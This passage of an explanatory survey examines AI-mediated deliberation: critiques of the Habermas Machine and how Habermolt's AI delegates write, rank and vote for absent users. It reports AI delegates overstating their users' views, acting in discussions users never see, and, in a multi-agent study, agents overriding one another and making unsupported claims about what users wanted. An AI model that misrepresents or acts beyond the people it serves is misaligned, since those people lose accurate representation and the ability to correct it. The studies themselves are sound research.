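Changes of opinion may violate a different assumption, that preferences stay the same throughout. As with human discussion, these changes could help if they made people's rankings more orderly. But the experiments recorded changes of opinion only on yes-or-no questions, where majority cycles can't occur, so the recorded changes are no evidence that rankings became more orderly.

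*United for change* (Elkind, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) models a process with open-ended options, in which people form coalitions around proposals that they prefer to the status quo. It gives conditions, on the space of proposals and on how coalitions form, under which the process is certain to end with a proposal that has the largest possible support. The evidence for the Habermas Machine comes from experiments instead.

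### Whether the machine seems too objective

In May 2025, *Science* published a letter by Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg about the study. According to *Letter in Science (2025)*, a summary by the research group MINT, they argue that participants may trust the machine because they misunderstand its design choices, such as how it ranks statements and how its developers tuned the models. They call for research into how perceived objectivity affects the results.

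In the nine-person example, the choice of voting rule changes the winner. The Schulze method picks draft a, while an instant-runoff count would drop b first and elect c by five votes to four. A participant who received a as "the group statement" could not tell that another respectable rule would have chosen c.

In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra raises a similar worry that people who think of a machine's statement as neutral may examine it less critically. Sætra suggests testing whether people judge identical statements differently when they come from a human or a machine. Tessler and colleagues told participants that an algorithm wrote the statements, but this doesn't answer Sætra's question.

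Evidence from other settings suggests that AI often has the opposite problem. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 people in Germany and found them less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs not because of but despite being perceived as AI*, participants considered a discussion partner less neutral when it was labelled as an AI. Neither result disproves Cohen and Kugelberg's argument, however, because if sceptical people stay away, those who take part may be unusually ready to trust the machine.

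### Whether agreement is the right target

Other critics object to the aim itself. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine treats agreement as a required output, so a group can't conclude that its differences are irreconcilable. Participants write twice and vote on statements alone, and never have to defend their reasons to each other. Palomo Hernández adds that requiring agreement misreads Habermas, who thinks people must be open to agreement but need not reach it, and has even called consensus "unattainable". Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, also questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator can produce.

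Tessler, Evans and colleagues reply that common ground, unlike consensus, is what people will accept for the purposes of a conversation, and that it may take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". They see the statements as proposals for further discussion or a later vote, not as binding decisions.

This answers part of the criticism. More than half of the groups were still divided at the end, and nothing prevented them from endorsing a statement that described the division. But the simulated election selects statements by predicted support, so a frank account of a conflict will reach the group only if the model predicts that people will rank it above smoother alternatives. The reply also doesn't address the lack of contact. Tessler, Evans and colleagues accept that private mediation may do little to build trust or empathy, although it frees people from social pressure. In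 surveys, participants said they felt able to influence the outcome most of the time and almost never felt unwanted pressure.

Palomo Hernández also describes the machine's standard of fairness as utilitarian. That description fits the 2022 predecessor, which added up predicted agreement, better than it fits a system that counts rankings. Spang and Coeckelbergh make the opposite complaint about counting rankings in a letter to *Science*, *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*. Like most voting rules, the Schulze method gives the same weight to someone whose livelihood depends on the answer as to someone who hardly cares.

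*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes changes that would address some of the objections. Every draft would have to list the conflicts it leaves unresolved. Participants could look up which contributions shaped each clause, challenge clauses that misrepresented them, and veto the result. The design has no test results yet.

### Wrong predictions, missing drafts and large groups

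Some practical criticisms come from the machine's developers. In 2026, Tessler, Evans and colleagues warned that the reward model may predict less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or find it hard to express their views. Everyone would then still have an equal vote in the simulated election, but the model would fill in some ballots wrongly. They suggest letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings, or having the machine ask questions when its predictions are uncertain.

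The machine can only choose from its 16 drafts, so even perfect predictions can't help if the right draft is missing. The developers prevented exact duplicates but had no method for making the drafts cover the range of opinions. If all the drafts lean towards the majority, the winner will too. The machine also doesn't check facts, so a misinformed group may get an inaccurate statement.

The experiments also rely on people writing what they really think. Participants had little reason not to, since nothing depended on the result. Tessler, Evans and colleagues expect that some people would learn to manipulate the machine with repeated use, and they leave open whether participants would act in good faith if the political stakes were real.

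Finally, the groups had no more than five members. A language model can summarize a thousand opinions, but it is hard for people to check that the summary is faithful, and a statement written to please everyone may have little substance. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest working in stages. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and each table would agree on a statement. The machine would then look for common ground within clusters of ten tables, and then among the ten clusters. People could inspect the statements at every stage.

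However, working in stages can let a minority view prevail. If each stage followed its majority, a view held by six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters would win with only 216 supporters out of 1,000. The revised statements give extra weight to minorities, which might reduce this danger, but the experiments did not test whether it does.

Larger groups don't reduce the work for each participant either. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and proposes that AI delegates do this for them.

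## AI delegates that keep voting for absent users

Habermolt is a public website where people's AI delegates write opinions, propose statements and vote while the people are away. Joseph Low, Oscar Duys and three co-authors reported on it in May 2026 in *Habermolt*. Like the 2020 proposal for voting proxies, the site gives each person their own delegate. But these delegates also write the options they vote on, and the voting has no last round.

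### How the platform works

A user starts by chatting with their delegate, which saves what it learns about the user's views in a text file called its memory. The delegate can then take part in discussions alone. On a schedule that the user chooses, it does the following:

1. It looks through the open discussions and joins those where it judges that it knows enough about the user's views.
2. It writes an opinion of two to four sentences on the user's behalf.
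3. It reads the other delegates' opinions. If an important position seems to be missing, it writes a statement that the whole group might accept.
4. It ranks all the statements written so far.

The platform combines the rankings with the Schulze method, as the Habermas Machine does. Users can also send their delegate to a particular discussion, and the delegate first interviews them about the topic.

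Delegates join at different times, and users can edit their delegate's memory, opinions, rankings and statements at any time. The platform recalculates the winner after each change. There is always a current winner, but it becomes final only if the person who started the discussion closes it.

### Where a new statement enters the rankings

Habermolt's count needs every delegate to rank every statement, but a new statement is missing from all the earlier rankings. The platform inserts it at the median, halfway down each ranking, and delegates can move it the next time they run. Low and colleagues call this an unbiased starting position, but it may be far higher than where the delegates would put the statement after reading it.

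Suppose nine delegates have ranked two statements, a and b. Five prefer a, so a is winning. One of those five then writes a third statement, d, and ranks it first, although the other eight would rank it last.

| Number of delegates | Before | When d enters | After everyone has ranked d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the author of d) | a, b | d, a, b | d, a, b |
| 4 | a, b | a, d, b | a, b, d |
| 4 | b, a | b, d, a | b, a, d |
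| Winner | a | d | a |

When d enters, it beats a by five to four, with the support of its author and the four delegates who prefer b. It beats b by the same margin, with the support of its author and the four others who prefer a. So d wins, although only its author has considered it. Once the other delegates have ranked it, it loses to both a and b by eight to one.

This doesn't happen to a leading statement with strong support. If statement a had started with six supporters, it would have beaten d by five to four. In general, a new statement starts out losing to any statement that most delegates rank in the top half of their lists.

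Placing new statements at the median also weakens the Schulze method's protection against near copies, which works only if voters rank the copies next to each other. If every delegate ranks the same statement last out of ten, a reworded copy would enter halfway up every list, above five statements including the original.

These provisional placements may last a long time. Low and colleagues found exactly one ranking for each delegate in each discussion, which they present as further evidence that delegates rarely revise their rankings. The platform could avoid the problem by leaving a new statement out of the count until most delegates have ranked it.

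### Delegates that sound alike

When Low and colleagues wrote their report, Habermolt had hosted 140 discussions, with 159 delegates and 2,404 opinions, or about 15 opinions per delegate. To see whether the opinions reflected different people, the researchers used software to score how similar in meaning opinions from the same discussion were, with identical texts scoring 1.

| How the delegate produced the opinion | Average similarity | Number of opinions |
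|---|---|---|
| Alone, from memory | 0.745 | 766 |
| Alone, running on the user's own system | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that delegates wrote alone began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Knowing more about the user didn't seem to make the opinions more distinct. Delegates with longer memories wrote opinions that were slightly more like everyone else's, with a correlation of 0.15.

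Delegates on users' own systems probably ran on a wider range of language models, but their opinions were just as similar. Low and colleagues therefore suspect that language models in general respond similarly to such topics. The comparison with interviews is weaker evidence, because it rests on only 33 opinions, and users who complete an interview may already have more distinctive views. A distinctive opinion may also be inaccurate. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, published in July 2026, Low and Duys point out that an interview can shape what people say. A parent may support banning social media for under-15s if the delegate asks about children's mental health, but oppose a ban if it asks whether the state should control what teenagers do online.

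Other studies have found similar uniformity. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave language models the profiles of fictional Korean citizens and asked them questions from national surveys. Two simulated citizens of the same sex, age group, education and region gave identical pairs of answers 46–47% of the time, compared with 4–8% for real people.

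The simulated citizens often changed their minds during discussions, but in five of the six models tested, groups ended up with nearly the same split of opinion whether or not members could see what the others wrote. So a change of position after a discussion among delegates doesn't show that the discussion caused it. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) similarly warns that agents may agree only because their positions were never far apart. Habermolt's delegates know something about a real individual, an advantage that Jang and colleagues' fictional citizens lacked.

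*Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Chen, Huang and Luo, 2025) models how this uniformity can distort a decision. Each delegate starts from the language model's default assumption about what people want and moves towards its user's real preference as the user reveals more. The group's decision is the average of the preferences the delegates express. Suppose preferences lie on a scale from 0 to 100, the default is 50, and each of two delegates has moved halfway from the default to its user's preference.

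| | What the users want | Average | What the delegates express | Group decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both users on the same side of the default | 80 and 70 | 75 | 65 and 60 | 62.5 |
| Users on opposite sides | 80 and 30 | 55 | 65 and 40 | 52.5 |

The delegates' errors add up when users are on the same side and largely cancel out when they are on opposite sides. Incentives widen this difference because explaining yourself to a delegate takes effort. Users on the same side each leave some of that work to the other, while users on opposite sides compete to reveal more. In this model, delegates therefore serve a group worst when its members share a view that the language model doesn't predict.

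### Judging a delegate by its effect on the group

A delegate doesn't need to copy its user's every word. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, define a faithful one by its effect: the group's outcome should be worth as much to the participants, on average, as if the person had taken part. They measure the shortfall as

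gap = largest difference between (expected payoffs with the people) and (expected payoffs with their delegates),

where "largest" means the worst case across all the decision procedures and payoffs under consideration. A delegate with a different writing style can have a gap of zero if style doesn't affect the outcome. But a small error that changes what happens in later rounds can produce a large gap.

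The researchers tested this with data from the Habermas Machine project, covering 1,662 discussions and 2,290 participants. They trained language models to predict a participant's critique of the group's first statement. They then gave these predicted critiques to the machine in place of the real ones, and used another model to estimate how much participants would agree with the revised statement.

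Critiques from models without this training significantly lowered predicted agreement, while those from trained models lowered it little or not at all, even when the models replaced everyone in the group. The most useful information about a participant was their writing on other questions. Demographic details alone were much less useful.

However, testing delegates one at a time is not enough, because a single delegate's errors may have no effect on the outcome. When Jarrett and colleagues replaced only one person's critique, a separate AI judge scored the resulting statements only 13% below the best possible result, even with the weakest model. When they replaced everybody's, the shortfall was 30%. They suggest that the machine tends to ignore unusual critiques. Voting can hide errors in the same way. In the earlier example, a system misread six of the 55 supporters of option A. Together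 these mistakes changed the result, but each delegate would have passed the test because A would still have won with any one of the mistakes alone.

These delegates also had an easier task than Habermolt's, because they had the participant's opinion on the question under discussion. A Habermolt delegate working alone has to infer that opinion from memory. Jarrett and colleagues intended their delegates for simulations that help design decision procedures, not as substitutes for people in real decisions.

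### Ten ways to write a joint statement

Low and colleagues tested whether having delegates both write and rank statements leads to good results by comparing Habermolt's process with nine alternatives on ten discussions. Two language models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether each statement or a baseline was closer to each user's profile and opinion. They also rated how specific the statements were, from 1 for a bare principle to 5 for something that reads like a law.

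| Method | Wins against the baseline (GPT, Claude) | Specificity (GPT, Claude) |
|---|---|---|
| One model reads all the opinions and writes a statement (the baseline) | 50%, 50% | 1.8, 1.4 |
| The same, with instructions to be specific | 26%, 87% | 3.9, 2.9 |
| Habermolt's process | 62%, 93% | 2.2, 1.5 |
| Habermolt's rankings, combined with the reward-model formula instead of the Schulze method | 57%, 88% | 2.3, 1.6 |
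| One model writes 15 statements and the delegates rank them | 24%, 36% | 2.3, 1.8 |

None of the other five methods beat Habermolt's process on either measure, so letting delegates write the statements did not make the results less representative, as the researchers had feared it might. The choice of voting rule also made little difference.

However, Habermolt's winning statements were vague, even though the delegates have instructions to rank vague statements low. A statement such as "AI systems should be transparent and accountable", which doesn't specify who should do what, would score 2.

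Low and colleagues conclude that a statement can't be both highly representative and highly specific. Of their two judges, GPT gave scores that show a steep trade-off, but Claude rated the specific statement almost as representative as Habermolt's and much more specific. Habermolt's process had also been active for weeks, while each alternative ran once. The judges worked from profiles that the delegates had written, so any misunderstanding in a profile would have affected the scores too.

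### Users who don't come back

Habermolt relies on users to catch their delegates' mistakes. Each week, it emails them the recent action that a language model rates most likely to misrepresent them, with a link to correct it. Yet of the 91 users whose delegates on the platform had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one.

Those who did return often found that their delegate had overstated their views. One user changed a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Others wanted to add a consideration the delegate had left out, or asked for simpler language. The delegates' instructions probably contribute to the overstatements and omissions, because they require a clear claim in the first sentence and forbid phrases such as "on the other hand". In the 12 exchanges where users explained what was wrong, they accepted a new version nine times and gave up three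 times. These figures may overstate how willing users are to make corrections, since about half of the exchanges followed a special reminder.

A user's correction usually updates the delegate's memory, but it doesn't change opinions the delegate has already submitted elsewhere. The user has to find and fix those one by one, so a single misunderstanding creates more work when the delegate is more active. On the platform, correcting a delegate's mistake also looks the same as the user changing their mind.

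Low and Duys think people rarely check because the discussions decide nothing. More people might return if the discussions had real consequences, but trust in their agents could also keep them away. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), a paper on agents that represent people's energy preferences, raises the possibility that helping to build an agent leads people to trust it too much.

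### Separate delegates or one shared agent

Giving everyone a separate agent can also leave the group worse off. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single agent that served all the users with teams in which each user had their own agent. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 on tasks where the users' requests competed. In the first two rows, 100% is the best possible result. In the third, 100% means that every urgent patient got an appointment in time and every patient who had to give up an appointment got a new one.

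| Task | One shared agent (Opus, Sonnet) | Separate agents that can exchange messages (Opus, Sonnet) |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing a computing budget among researchers | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Adding code fixes to a shared project before a deadline | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Booking urgent clinic appointments when information arrives in pieces | 85%, 60% | 70%, 45% |

On a fourth task, arranging group meals and trips, the shared agent met a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent had seen it before ordering in only 47–67% of cases. The agents also overrode one another and made unsupported claims about what people wanted. As the teams sharing a computing budget grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

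These agents had no voting procedure to settle their conflicts, so the results don't apply directly to Habermolt. Separate agents also don't necessarily do worse than a shared one. With better instructions, teams of Opus agents reached 95% across all the clinic scenarios, compared with 84% for the shared agent. On the group orders, Paliskara and colleagues reran cases that the teams had failed, but stopped agents from ordering until they had read their messages. With this rule, 73% of Opus teams met the request, compared with 46% when the cases were rerun without it. The equivalent for Habermolt would be to require delegates to read a new statement before it counts.

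### A vote that never ends

Ordinary elections take place at intervals, most people vote on the same day, and the result stands until the next election. Habermolt has none of these features, though Thompson (2004) argues in *Election Time* that each rests on fundamental democratic values.

In return, latecomers can still take part and mistakes can be corrected. Having no known last round can also limit an agenda setter, as in models of endless majority voting. But once somebody acts on the result, that round becomes the last. If a council adopted whichever statement was leading on 1 June, whoever wrote d could submit it on 31 May and win before the other delegates had ranked it. The person who started the discussion could also make d win by closing the discussion at the right moment. Once the rules fix when the result counts, Gibbard's theorems apply again.

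The last author has another advantage: delegates can read everyone's opinions before they write, so a late statement can target the weaknesses of the leading statement. Habermolt instructs its own delegates to look for common ground, but users who run a delegate on their own system can give it other instructions. Low and Duys acknowledge that people could also send in several delegates. If a leads b by five to four, two extra delegates for b would reverse the result.

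Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, measured how much users' instructions affect their delegates' influence. In 5,947 simulated discussions, delegates argued over how to divide a budget among four priorities, and another AI agent wrote the final version. Delegates had more influence if their users told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or ask for specific percentages. Exaggerating those percentages helped less than stating them honestly. Delegates also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 instead of any of the four other models tested. People with the same preferences could therefore get different results because they chose different models.

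The researchers also had 746 people try three ways of taking part in such a decision. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 when people joined the AI agents' discussion themselves, 6.9 when a delegate spoke for them, and 6.1 when a single AI interviewed them and decided alone. They considered the first two about equally fair, but 80% were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

These participants knew that a decision was under way and saw the result. Habermolt's users may not even know which discussions their delegates have joined, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for the outcome. A statement can win on the votes of delegates whose users have never seen it, and any of those users could later disown the vote and change the winner. Low and Duys accept that predicting what someone wants does not give a delegate a mandate to act for them. They warn that if users never return,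 a delegate ends up reflecting the company that built its language model.
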